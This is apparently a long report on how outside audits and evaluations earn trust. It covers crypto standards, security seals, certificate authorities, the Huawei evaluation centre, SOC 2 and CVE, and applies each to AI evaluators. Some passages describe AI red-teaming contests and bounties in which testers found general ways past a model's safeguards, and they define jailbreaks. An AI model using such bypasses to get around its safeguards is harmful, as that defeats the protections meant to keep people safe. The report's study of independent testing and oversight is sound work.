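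In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, suggested that the trapdoor was real, and NIST told everyone to stop using the design. Kelsey, one of NIST's own cryptographers, said in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015) that NIST had relied on the NSA for expertise it lacked and that the editing committee had "ignored or minimized feedback from outside".

Critics took part in the process for this standard too, and they were right, but NIST did not have to answer them. An AI evaluator that invites comments on a draft and then publishes it without replying to objections would be following this process more than the AES contest.

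NIST handled the aftermath better. It opened its records to seven outside experts, who wrote separate reports because the law did not allow them to write a joint one. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, includes those reports in full, so readers could see where the experts differed. Vint Cerf of Google thought NIST's staff were "probably overly hard on themselves", while Edward Felten of Princeton called their trust in the NSA "a serious mistake". Both wanted NIST to have enough expertise of its own to overrule the NSA.

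Felten also reported that someone at NIST said the agency had asked whether there *was* a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to approve a design that *could* have one. AI evaluators can ask the same about their contracts, and refuse terms that would let a developer hide something even if they are confident that the developer is hiding nothing.

In 2016 NIST adopted new rules, which Nextgov's *NIST pledges 'global acceptability' in crypto standards* (2016) described as part of an effort to win back trust. Under these rules, NIST publishes and answers comments on a draft, credits the NSA's contributions, and explains where any fixed numbers in a design came from. Kelsey had doubted that procedural changes would be enough without more in-house expertise and a different culture.

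### Contests and bounties for AI

Developers and evaluators have borrowed the open contest for AI, where people call the attacks *red-teaming*. Four of the larger events were:

| Event | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public challenge at the DEF CON hacker conference, August 2023 | About 2,200 people testing eight language models | More than 17,000 conversations |
| Anthropic's private bounty for defeating a new safeguard, 2024 | 183 people, more than 3,000 hours | Nobody found one method that worked on all ten forbidden questions |
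| Anthropic's public contest on a later version, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a single general method; Anthropic paid $55,000 |
| Contest run by the company Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute, spring 2025 | Nearly 2,000 people attacking 22 AI agents | 1.8 million attacks, of which more than 60,000 succeeded |

Anthropic's two events suggest that a clean test result can be misleading. The private bounty could have made the safeguard seem close to unbreakable, but the public found a general way around it within about a week. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic had changed the safeguard in between so that it refused fewer harmless questions.

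In the Gray Swan figures, about one attack in 30 succeeded. Even at that rate, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming every attempt was independent and equally likely to succeed.

In nearly all such events, the organiser chooses the target and writes the rules. When Anthropic offers a bounty, it decides which system people may attack, which questions are forbidden and what counts as an answer. That is a reasonable way to improve a safeguard, but it does much less to win over a sceptic who thinks the company is testing the wrong thing. Nobody can win a prize for showing that the real danger is in an internal model outside the contest.

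Invited testing has the same weakness. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes an October 2024 workshop at which OpenAI's Lama Ahmad listed three kinds of outside work the company does: recruited red-teamers, specialist partners such as government institutes, and research collaborations. All three depend on the company's agreement. Rumman Chowdhury, whose nonprofit Humane Intelligence helped run the DEF CON challenge, complained at the workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

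### Testing without an invitation

Critics who test a public model without the developer's permission can choose what to test, but they may break the terms of use, lose their accounts or even be sued. In March 2024 several hundred researchers, journalists and lawyers signed an open letter asking developers for a *safe harbour*, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find.

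Security researchers already have some protection of this kind. At the workshop Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council explained that it covers tests of security but may not cover tests for bias, discrimination or harmful answers, so the law needs to include these explicitly. He also said that real examples of research that people had abandoned for fear of the consequences would help the case. Stanford HAI reports broad agreement among the speakers that AI testers needed more protection. (They also wanted a settled way to report flaws, which a later section covers.)

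Progress since then has mostly been voluntary. In October 2024 the US copyright authorities declined to exempt this kind of AI research from the ban on bypassing digital locks, and their next regular review will not finish until 2027. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, published a safe harbour for AI research that firms can choose to adopt. A developer that adopts it gives up some power over its critics, but the developers that critics most distrust can decline. A law would remove that choice, but neither a law nor the voluntary safe harbour would help anyone test a model that the developer has not released.

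### Difficult participants

Some people will join in bad faith, to delay a finding or to collect material for an attack on it. Their motives hardly matter in a cryptography contest, where an attack either works or fails, but they matter much more when the product is a judgement, because a hostile participant can always raise one more doubt. An evaluator could set a deadline for objections and ask objectors to propose a test for each one and state what result would settle it. Watts's complaint about siting met most of that standard, and Berkeley Earth learned something by testing it, whatever he did afterwards.

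Watching only the outsiders for bad faith is also a mistake. Felten thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had planted the trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG. If so, the worst bad-faith participant in these cases was an expert government partner with a seat on the drafting committee, and the people the committee dismissed were acting in good faith.

Giving opposing views equal numbers of seats can create false balance. The Forecasting Research Institute had good reason to recruit 11 people for each side, because it was studying the disagreement. But the organisers chose those numbers, so they don't show that experts were evenly divided. For the same reason, an evaluator shouldn't average the views of its critics and supporters or give either side a veto. It can state its own conclusion and print the dissent with the dissenter's reasons, as NIST's advisory committee did with its seven reports.

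Delay is probably the most serious practical problem. AES took almost five years from announcement to final standard, and NIST warns that its competitions are "lengthy and resource intensive". An AI developer may replace a model within months. Evaluators could avoid much of the delay by agreeing with sceptics once on the tasks, the scoring and the meaning of the results, then running the test quickly on every new model. They would have to reopen the agreement as models improved, because even a well-designed test can run out of hard tasks, as METR's did.

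Finally, an organiser can choose critics who are easy to persuade. Muller was more open to persuasion than the headlines implied, and a developer that recruits its own red-teamers can leave out its fiercest opponents without saying so. The evaluator could ask well-known critics to nominate the participants, because sceptics will not care much what a participant concludes if they don't regard that person as one of their own.

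### When the sceptics stay sceptical

On this evidence, taking part rarely converts people with firm views, but it can still show what they disagree about. Before Berkeley Earth, people could argue about weather stations, cities, data adjustments and carbon dioxide all at once when they argued about global warming. Afterwards, Curry's remaining dispute with Muller was about causes, and anyone who still attributed the warming to cities had to explain why rural stations showed the same warming.

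Taking part also puts both sides' predictions on record. Most of the questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's study will have answers in 2030, when readers can see which group forecast the first seven years better. The result won't settle who is right about 2100, as Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge, but it will be better evidence than how confident each side is.

People who have not made up their minds are the most likely to benefit. Rosenberg and colleagues found that a highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, so a respected critic's verdict may carry weight with people who would ignore METR's. Even a hostile verdict could help. Suppose a known critic of METR had seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the study of its research speed, and wrote that the measurements were sound but that AI was responsible for much less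 than 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have won that critic over, but readers would have had a second opinion on evidence they could not see.

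## What do the successes and failures of security auditing show?

Software companies were paying outsiders to look for weaknesses in their systems decades before anyone tested a frontier model. The industry has already tried several of the arrangements people now propose for AI.

Security firms sell roughly three things. In a *penetration test*, they attack a client's system with permission and report how far they got. In a *code review*, they read the source code and look for mistakes an attacker could use. A *certificate of compliance* states that the client meets a list of requirements, such as encrypting customers' data.

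When a tester or reviewer finds a flaw, the client's engineers can follow the same steps and watch the system fail. A clean result is weaker evidence, but someone can still refute it by finding a flaw that the review missed. In 2014 the firm iSEC Partners published a review of TrueCrypt, a disk encryption program. Worried users had raised the money for the review. The next year James Forshaw, a Google researcher, found two serious flaws in code that iSEC had covered. Because iSEC had published the scope of its review, anyone could see that it had missed these flaws.

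A certificate that a company follows security procedures is hard to refute. The company can follow every required procedure and still write a bad line of code, so finding that line doesn't show that the auditor was wrong. An auditor who never looked at the procedures could issue the same certificate. Reducing an audit report to a pass also leaves out any exceptions and doubts the report lists.

When METR finds that a model can finish a certain task, the finding is like the result of a penetration test, because other people can watch the model do it. The auditors that six companies have promised to hire under the White House accord will mostly judge whether a company follows its own safety policy, which is closer to issuing a certificate.

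### Privacy seals

From the late 1990s, websites could pay TRUSTe for a seal to display to visitors worried about privacy. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked whether the sites with seals deserved them, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software entered a fresh email address in each site's forms and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the site's programs on a virtual computer to look for spyware.

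| Popular websites | Number | Share that SiteAdvisor's data marked as untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With a privacy seal from BBBOnLine, a stricter rival | 287 | 1.0% |

Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to have TRUSTe's seal. A rational visitor who saw the seal should therefore have become slightly more suspicious. The pattern also held among sites with forms or downloads, so it was not just because TRUSTe's members ran more complicated sites.

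Edelman attributes this to *adverse selection*, in which the people most eager to buy something are the ones the seller should worry about. A seal is worth little to a famous shop but a lot to a site that plans to flood its visitors with email. One certified site produced 485 messages a week to a single test address. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves, charged up to $7,999 a year, and earned no such fee from a site it turned away. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

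The first members were reputable, and later ones could borrow their reputation. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (This assumes that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.)

TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to change something first. Even if both claims were true, they did not answer the criticism, because a site can correct its privacy policy and still be worse than one that never applied. A better defence was that TRUSTe's rules did not forbid spyware or heavy emailing, so SiteAdvisor was testing for things the seal had never covered. But most visitors probably took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, as Edelman assumed. Edelman disclosed sitting on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. In 2014 the US Federal Trade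 Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly re-checks it told the public it carried out, and TRUSTe settled the case.

BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, and only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy. These numbers are too small to show that its seal was informative, and Edelman's estimate for complex sites alone suggests the opposite. BBBOnLine later closed the scheme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

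A voluntary seal for AI developers could attract the wrong applicants in the same way. But an outsider could not expose it as Edelman did, because there are only a handful of frontier developers to compare. Each developer would also have more power over the auditor, since losing one of six possible clients would matter far more than TRUSTe losing one of its 1,554 members. An advantage of the small number is that a law could require every developer to undergo an audit, which would eliminate self-selection.

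### DigiNotar and the browser makers

When someone connects to a bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. Companies called *certificate authorities* vouch for websites by signing digital certificates. In 2011, nearly any authority that a browser trusted could vouch for any site.

DigiNotar was a certificate authority that the Dutch government used for its own online services. The accounting firm PwC had audited it against a European standard. In the summer of 2011, an intruder used DigiNotar's systems to issue 531 fraudulent certificates, including one for Google's sites. iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security* reported that this may have compromised up to 300,000 users in Iran.

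DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July and cancelled the false certificates it knew about, but didn't tell the public. According to its parent company, an outside security audit then concluded that DigiNotar had cancelled all of them. But DigiNotar had missed the one for Google, which an Iranian user discovered in August when Google's Chrome browser displayed a warning. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for Google.

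The security company Fox-IT investigated the DigiNotar breach. It wrote a 13-page interim report for DigiNotar, Prins (2011), *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"*, and the Dutch interior ministry commissioned the 101-page final report, Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), *Black Tulip*. CIO's *One year after DigiNotar breach, Fox-IT details extent of compromise* reports that DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments behind a firewall, but did not strictly enforce the divisions and allowed many exceptions to the firewall's rules. An auditor using a checklist could have correctly recorded that DigiNotar had a firewall and separate segments without detecting these weaknesses.

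IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reports that Google, Microsoft and Mozilla moved to distrust every certificate DigiNotar had issued after the number of false ones came out. This in effect put DigiNotar out of business, and it was bankrupt within the month.

Browser makers have since supervised certificate authorities more systematically. Each of the main ones runs a *root programme*, a list of the authorities its software trusts and the rules for staying on it. Authorities must still have yearly audits, and they must also explain their mistakes in public, where anyone can question them.

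Google's engineers also designed *Certificate Transparency*, a system of public logs. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates from public authorities unless they come with proof that the authority submitted them to such logs. A log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single value remains. If the operator alters or deletes an old entry, that final value changes, and anyone who kept the earlier value can detect the tampering. Checking also takes little computation, since about 30 hashes are enough to prove that a certificate is in a log of a billion.

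In 2015 Google discovered from these logs that the security company Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission, and browsers eventually stopped trusting Symantec's certificates. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established American certificate authority. Google said Entrust had repeatedly broken the rules and then failed to make the improvements it promised, though nobody had hacked the company. Mozilla followed, and Entrust sold its certificate business. Chrome kept accepting Entrust's older certificates until they expired, which gave Entrust's customers time to switch.

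The logs are useful only if somebody reads them. Starting in February 2024, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for an internet address belonging to Cloudflare. This became public in September 2025, and Cloudflare admitted that it had failed to notice the certificates.

AI has no obvious equivalent of the browser maker, which serves the people at risk, takes no fee from the certificate authority and can act alone. Cloud companies could refuse to host a model whose developer failed an audit, but the largest either build frontier models or own shares in companies that do. Certificate authorities are also easy to replace. A website can buy its next certificate elsewhere in an afternoon, whereas cutting off one of the three or four leading AI developers would disrupt millions of people, so the developer would know that no one would carry out the threat.

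It would be easier to copy the logs, which would give evaluators a public place to announce each evaluation before they know the result.

### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems. The vendor writes a *security target*, which lists what the product is supposed to protect and the threats it should protect against. The vendor then chooses and pays a laboratory to test the product against that document. A national body licenses the laboratory, reviews its work and issues the certificate, which more than 30 countries recognise.

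Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, attacked the practice of vendors paying laboratories to evaluate their products in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). Under an earlier American scheme, the government evaluated the products it meant to rely on. Once vendors paid, Anderson argued, they would look for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions and charged the least. Laboratories could in theory lose their licences for poor work, but Anderson thought this threat was too weak to matter. The process had proved unsatisfactory in half a dozen disputed cases he had worked on.

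In 2008 Anderson and two colleagues, Saar Drimer and Steven Murdoch, showed that they could tap card details and PINs from two payment terminals common in British shops, one of them with just a bent paperclip. The banks' trade body had described the terminals as evaluated under Common Criteria, but the terminals had never been certified, and the researchers could not obtain the laboratory's report.

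The scheme's defenders can fairly reply that this was not a certified product, that the national body checks each laboratory's work, and that a certificate means only that a product met its published security target. Since 2014 the member countries have mostly limited mutual recognition to less demanding evaluations and to those that follow a shared specification for the type of product, so vendors have less freedom to choose the requirements their products are tested against.

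This is a good defence of what the certificate means, but it relies on buyers to read the security target. Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned a fairly high rating in 2002 against a specification that assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent. That assumption might suit a locked office, but a buyer who knew only the rating could easily have thought the system was safe to connect to the internet.

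AI evaluators would struggle to achieve even this. Engineers can specify that a smart card must never reveal its key, and a laboratory can try the known ways of extracting it. No comparable specification exists for a model that "does not help with dangerous tasks", because people disagree about which tasks are dangerous and how much help is too much. Without one, a laboratory paid by the vendor has even more room to be lenient, because nobody can point to the requirement it ignored. AI evaluators would still do well to publish the exact claim they test, and Apollo's plan to test specific claims at OpenAI is a step in that direction.

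### Huawei's evaluation centre

In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei, which supplied equipment for Britain's telephone networks, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) near Oxford. Its staff, who were Huawei employees working in a Huawei-owned building, searched the company's products for weaknesses that might threaten British security. In 2013 a parliamentary committee called this a "self-policing arrangement" and wanted GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, to employ the staff, according to Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei's cyber security unit, "the Cell"*.

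The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by the National Security Adviser, rejected that idea. Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have made it harder for anyone but its own employees to see all the code. The government left the staff where they were and took control of most other things:

- GCHQ led the appointment of senior staff, and everyone needed a high level of British security clearance.
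- GCHQ chaired a board that oversaw the centre. Huawei executives sat on it, but GCHQ had the final say in any disagreement.
- The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, decided which products mattered to national security and approved the programme of work.
- Huawei had deadlines for handing over code and equipment.
- The government paid for a yearly audit of whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.
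- The board reported to the National Security Adviser, who controlled who received the report.

The board promised to consider Huawei's objections to publishing commercially sensitive details, but only to the extent that it could still report the risks. METR's redaction terms at Anthropic are nearly the opposite.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering. The centre had examined 39 products in a year and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British phone companies. The board could give only "limited assurance" that the long-term risks were manageable. The report had no confidential annex, so the public could read the board's full assessment.

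Huawei's rules required programmers to use safe versions of certain memory-copying functions. In the software for a mobile base station, the centre counted more than 5,000 direct uses of the safe versions and over 600 of the unsafe ones. It also found places where somebody had redefined the name of a safe function so that it ran the unsafe one. A compliance audit would probably have missed these redefinitions, because an auditor who searched the code for the approved name would have found it and passed the product.

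Huawei (2019) overstated the findings when it responded that the report confirmed there were no "backdoors" in its technology. The National Cyber Security Centre had said it did not believe the defects came from Chinese state interference. But the HCSEC Oversight Board also reported that nobody could yet be sure the source code HCSEC examined was the code running in British networks. Any AI evaluator who tests a model supplied by its developer faces the same uncertainty about whether it is the model in use.

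The safeguards did not always work. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) found that Huawei had delivered six of nine requested pieces of hardware late, and that a contractual matter had limited the government's choice of products. The centre also had to work within a budget agreed with Huawei. Huawei fixed the specific vulnerabilities that the centre reported in 2020, but the board saw no overall improvement in Huawei's engineering quality that year.

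The government's bargaining position probably mattered at least as much as any of the terms, though one case cannot show which terms mattered most. Huawei wanted to sell in Britain and the government could shut it out, so the board had little reason to fear losing access over a harsh report. In July 2020 the government did decide to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks by 2027, after American sanctions made the equipment harder to vet.

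A government might be less willing to embarrass a domestic AI company that it regards as a national asset. The centre could also check Huawei's code against definite standards, by counting breaches of the company's own coding rules and looking up known flaws in old components. An AI evaluator with the same legal powers would still have to argue about what counts as a defect.

### Published reports and rubber stamps

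Some commercial security firms, including Trail of Bits, NCC Group and Cure53, publish full reports when clients agree. A good report gives the version of the code the firm examined, what it left out, and how many days or weeks its staff spent. It lists each flaw with its severity and often records, after a second look, whether the client fixed it. A reader who learns that two people spent a week on a huge program will not take a short list of flaws as proof that the program is safe. The Huawei board followed a similar practice. In 2021 it published the centre's headcount of 39 and the number of evaluations, and admitted that the problem of late deliveries "remains unresolved" from earlier years.

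AI evaluators could copy nearly all of this, but fixes to a model are less reliable than fixes to code. A programmer who corrects a faulty line can usually close that hole permanently, and a tester can confirm it. A developer that trains a model to refuse one harmful request may find that it answers a rephrased version, and the next round of training may undo the improvement. When an evaluator reports a problem as fixed, it should therefore give the model version and date, and it should run the old attacks again on each new model.

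SOC 2 reports are usually confidential, and a recent dispute suggests that this can hide problems. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant assesses a company's controls over security and sometimes related matters such as privacy. The company buys the report mainly to reassure its customers. Companies often advertise the report as a certificate, although Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* points out that it is not one. In February 2026, the same journal's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* warned that software vendors offering faster and cheaper reports were putting the whole service at risk.

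The next month an anonymous customer accused one such vendor, Delve, of writing the auditors' conclusions itself. In *Delve*, deepdelver (2026) analysed 494 SOC 2 reports, many of them drafts, from a leaked spreadsheet. One passage about the client's security appeared word for word in 493 of them. Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the client had described its own system.

The identical results are harder to explain than the shared wording, which proves little on its own because auditors often use templates. In all 259 reports that covered a period of time, the auditor recorded no security incidents, no significant changes to key staff or their roles, and no departing customers. If each company had a 95% chance of getting through its period without a significant staff change, the chance that all 259 did so would be about one in 600,000.

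Delve denies fraud. Villpress reports that Delve's chief executive admitted the company "grew too fast and fell short", blamed a targeted cyberattack, and said the accuser had manipulated the data or taken it out of context. Delve offered its customers new audits, and the start-up investor Y Combinator cut ties with the company.

The price should perhaps have been a warning. deepdelver recalls an opening offer of $15,000, which fell to $6,000 with a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the penetration testers, they would have earned only $30 an hour. Gujarat's pollution auditors also charged less than a proper audit cost. In both trades, the buyers wanted a document, and the people who relied on it had no say in the price.

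The accountants' professional body has since tightened its checks on firms that do this work. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements ethics risks with tool providers* warns auditors against contracts that limit their power to set the scope, obtain evidence or report deficiencies. Several AI evaluators have accepted at least one of these limits in their contracts with developers.

The leak revealed the copying because outsiders could compare hundreds of reports. Six AI developers will not produce 259 audits, so readers will have to tell from a single report whether an AI auditor did the work. They can do that only if the report describes tests that somebody else could repeat, including at least some that the developer failed.

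## What does the CVE system for naming software flaws show?

Outsiders can compare reports much more easily when everyone uses the same name for the same flaw. Security companies once used their own names, so a single flaw found by two scanning tools could look like two different flaws. Since 1999 the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme has given publicly known software flaws shared identifiers, such as CVE-2024-11053. It now has more than 300,000 records, and several groups want something similar for AI.

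### From discovery to record

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on August 25. They define a vulnerability, roughly, as a weakness that someone can exploit to read, alter or block access to something the product should protect. A flaw usually gets its name in four steps:

1. Someone finds the flaw and asks a *numbering authority*, an organisation with permission to assign identifiers, for a number. The authority whose scope fits best gets the first chance to assign one. This is often the vendor.
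2. The authority decides whether the flaw is real and whether it is one flaw or several. It often reserves a number privately while the vendor prepares a fix.
3. Once the authority makes the flaw public, it has 72 hours to publish a record. The record must name a product that is or may be affected and, where possible, the type of flaw.
4. Other organisations add information, such as a severity score from 0 to 10.

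| Organisation | Role |
|---|---|
| MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government | Runs the system and assigns numbers as a last resort |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Pays for the system and adds scores to records |
| The CVE board, with 21 members and three liaisons | Approves the rules and can dismiss a numbering authority |
| Nearly 500 numbering authorities | Assign numbers and write records |
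| NIST | Adds scores and other details in its own National Vulnerability Database |

### When the vendor says no

A vendor that numbers flaws in its own products has a conflict of interest, because each number is a public admission that something was wrong. It may prefer to call a flaw an ordinary bug, or to put three flaws under one number. But the vendor also knows the code best and needs time to fix a flaw before attackers hear about it. The CVE rules therefore let vendors make the first decision about numbering, but that decision can be overruled.

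If a flaw is already public and the vendor refuses to number it or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation, called a *root*, must decide whether the flaw is real. If it is, the root has 72 hours from learning of the refusal to get another authority to number it. If the flaw is still private and the vendor denies that it exists, the finder can open a dispute. A vendor also loses its right to be first to number a flaw if it makes people accept terms that would restrict publication before they can request a number.

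Someone who finds a software flaw can appeal to an organisation outside the vendor. AI evaluators have no equivalent. Transluce can appeal against a redaction to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the Foundation is part of OpenAI's structure.

These appeals can go either way. In one case the CVE Board discussed, an authority complained on a researcher's behalf about how a vendor had handled a report. MITRE put the two in touch, and the complaining authority eventually published the record itself. In June 2026 MITRE sided with the developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, who had refused to assign a CVE number to a bug they had already fixed. In *a CVE dispute*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), complained that MITRE had asked for the same explanation more than once.

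Anyone can also dispute a published record. Under an older version of the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, a dispute could go up through the roots to a council, and if the council declined to hear it, the previous decision was final. The CVE Program (2025) revised the policy in July of that year because many people found the process complex and opaque.

When someone disputes a CVE record, the authority often keeps it, tags it "disputed" and explains why, so readers can see both views. Sometimes it withdraws the record instead. Tod Beardsley, a CVE board member, counted both outcomes in runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026). Of about 40,000 records numbered for 2025, only 120 had the tag in January 2026, and authorities had withdrawn another 18 after a dispute. Those 18 were about 13% of the disputed records, compared with 44% (82 of 187) for 2024. Beardsley suggests that disputes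 may be rare because most records are basically sound, or because the process is too much trouble, but the count cannot show which.

### Bad reports, and two ways to respond

In 2023 someone obtained the identifier CVE-2020-19909 for a curl bug that could make the program wait the wrong length of time before retrying a download. The project had fixed the bug in 2019. NIST's database at first rated its severity 9.8 out of 10. Stenberg (2023), in *Bogus CVE follow-ups*, complained that people can get an identifier by supplying very little detail, and questioned why MITRE allowed a record with so little information.

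Stenberg disliked having to join the system to protect curl from it, but he saw no other way. Curl became its own numbering authority in January 2024. This did not give it control over records that others had already published. When curl tried to get one withdrawn, MITRE replied that the flaw deserved a number and that a "disputed" tag would confuse the public less. Stenberg had to argue the case through Red Hat, a software company.

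The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, became its own numbering authority a month after curl and took nearly the opposite approach. Its developers reason that almost any kernel bug could be a security problem for somebody, so they assign CVE numbers to a very large share of their fixes. In a social media discussion that Stenberg started, a kernel developer put the rate at 13 a day. That is about 4,700 a year, equal to more than a tenth of all the records numbered for 2025.

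The number of CVEs is therefore a better guide to how a project assigns them than to how safe its software is. Similarly, an AI developer that recorded every way around its safeguards would look far worse than one that recorded none, so ranking developers by their number of known flaws would reward those that hid them.

AI has also made bad reports easier to produce. According to JFrog's *Vulnerability or not a Vulnerability* (2026), curl stopped paying for bug reports in January after a flood of AI-written ones that looked plausible at first. A register of AI flaws would attract such reports too. It could refuse any report that did not include steps someone else could repeat, but it could not reject all AI-written reports, since models such as Claude Mythos Preview now find serious flaws.

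### One name, two scores

In December 2024 the curl project published CVE-2024-11053 and rated it low severity. Within days CISA scored it 9.1, or critical, and some news sites picked it up, which annoyed Stenberg (2024), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2024*. CISA's analysts had to score thousands of products they did not write, so curl's developers were probably better placed to judge the flaw, though they also had more reason to play it down.

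Both sides used the same identifier, so a reader could find both ratings, look at the code and decide between them. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* calls the CVE list a "dictionary or glossary", and people can use it without agreeing about the flaws it lists. METR, Apollo Research and a developer could likewise use one name for a behaviour in a particular version of a model, even if they disagreed about how dangerous it was. At present an outsider often can't tell whether two evaluators' reports describe the same problem.

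Separating naming from scoring also limited the damage when NIST fell behind. In early 2024 NIST sharply cut back the analysis it added to new records, and by the end of the year well over 10,000 records were waiting for it. Numbering authorities kept publishing records, and CISA took over some of the scoring. If one organisation had done both jobs, new flaws might have gone unnamed as well as unscored.

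### The day the money nearly ran out

On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned that its government contract to run CVE would expire the next day. If the contract had lapsed, the programme would have stopped adding new records and its website would eventually have gone offline, according to The Record. CISA extended the contract late that night, as Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported. The extension lasted 11 months.

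According to CPO Magazine, CISA official Nick Andersen later called the episode a "workflow issue" with paperwork and said the agency had never meant to stop paying. Even if he is right, it is worrying that a paperwork problem at one agency could have stopped a system that security teams worldwide use every day.

Several groups began building alternatives:

- Some CVE board members set up the **CVE Foundation**, a nonprofit that would run the programme with public and private money. One of its officers, Kent Landfield, said CVE was "too important to be vulnerable itself", as quoted in Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025).
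- **The European Union** launched its own vulnerability database in May 2025.
- **GCVE**, started by a computer security centre in Luxembourg, is decentralised. Each participating organisation has its own prefix and assigns numbers without asking a central body.

No single funder can shut down a decentralised system, but it is hard to stop two participants from giving the same flaw different identifiers. The European database and GCVE reduce this problem by listing the matching CVE numbers, so they still depend partly on the system they were meant to back up.

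CISA has kept control of the CVE programme. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA renegotiated the contract and apparently moved CVE to a protected line in its budget. Board members learned in January that the money would last well beyond March, but even they could not see the contract. Energy Central's commentary *The good news is CISA will probably keep paying for the CVE* puts the contract's value at about $40 million. It says the CVE Foundation had arranged more than enough money to take over, but CISA had campaigned hard to keep the programme.

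Congress then considered making CISA's control permanent. An amendment to the yearly defence bill would put the programme and its board under CISA by law, Beardsley wrote for the security company runZero (2026). The board would shrink to at most 15 members. CISA's director would appoint most of them but could remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty, and the programme could keep unspent money from one year to the next. The House rejected the rules for debating the bill on June 30, so members did not vote on the amendment then. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* that CISA officials warned in August against rigid rules that could stop the programme from adapting.

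Beardsley likes much of the amendment, partly because the present board cannot make MITRE update its website or raise its standards for data. But he worries that other countries may leave a system that formally belongs to the American government. CISA already had a lot of influence, since it paid for everything and held three of the 24 seats. The amendment would make that influence official and put some limits on it.

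In September CISA published a plan to improve the quality of CVE records. Outside experts were sceptical, partly because the agency had not released its baseline measurements (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). Without those, nobody outside CISA can tell whether quality improves. In October the head of CISA's vulnerability response work announced that she was leaving.

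By late 2026, CVE's funding looked safer, but the programme still depended on one agency, CISA, much as Epoch AI depends on one foundation. CVE's users are better protected than Epoch's in one respect, because CVE's records are public and free to copy. If CISA stopped paying, another organisation could continue from the existing list. An AI flaw register should also make its records public and free to copy from the start.

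### Could AI developers simply use CVE?

OpenAI is already a CVE numbering authority. Its assignment policy (OpenAI, 2025) covers technical flaws, such as those that could expose data. It excludes *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and other problems with what a model says or does. OpenAI also generally won't assign CVE numbers to flaws on its own servers.

The CVE rules forbid an authority from refusing to number a flaw solely because the technology is AI or a cloud service. They also say authorities should disclose flaws that could cause significant harm. OpenAI could reply that customers need to do nothing about a flaw it fixes on its own servers, which is reasonable for a routine fix but less so for a flaw that could cause such harm.

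Even a willing developer would struggle to fit a model's behaviour into CVE. The rules advise against assigning CVE numbers to ways of bypassing an "inherently imperfect" defence, and a model's training to refuse harmful requests is clearly imperfect. They also advise against numbering flaws in products that were never publicly available, which would exclude flaws in the internal prototype that mainly drove the attack on Hugging Face.

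### A common report for AI flaws

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a separate system for AI in their 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. It would have a standard flaw report, legal protection for people who test in good faith, and a coordinating centre that passes each report to every developer it concerns. The centre would be useful because the same jailbreak can work on several companies' models.

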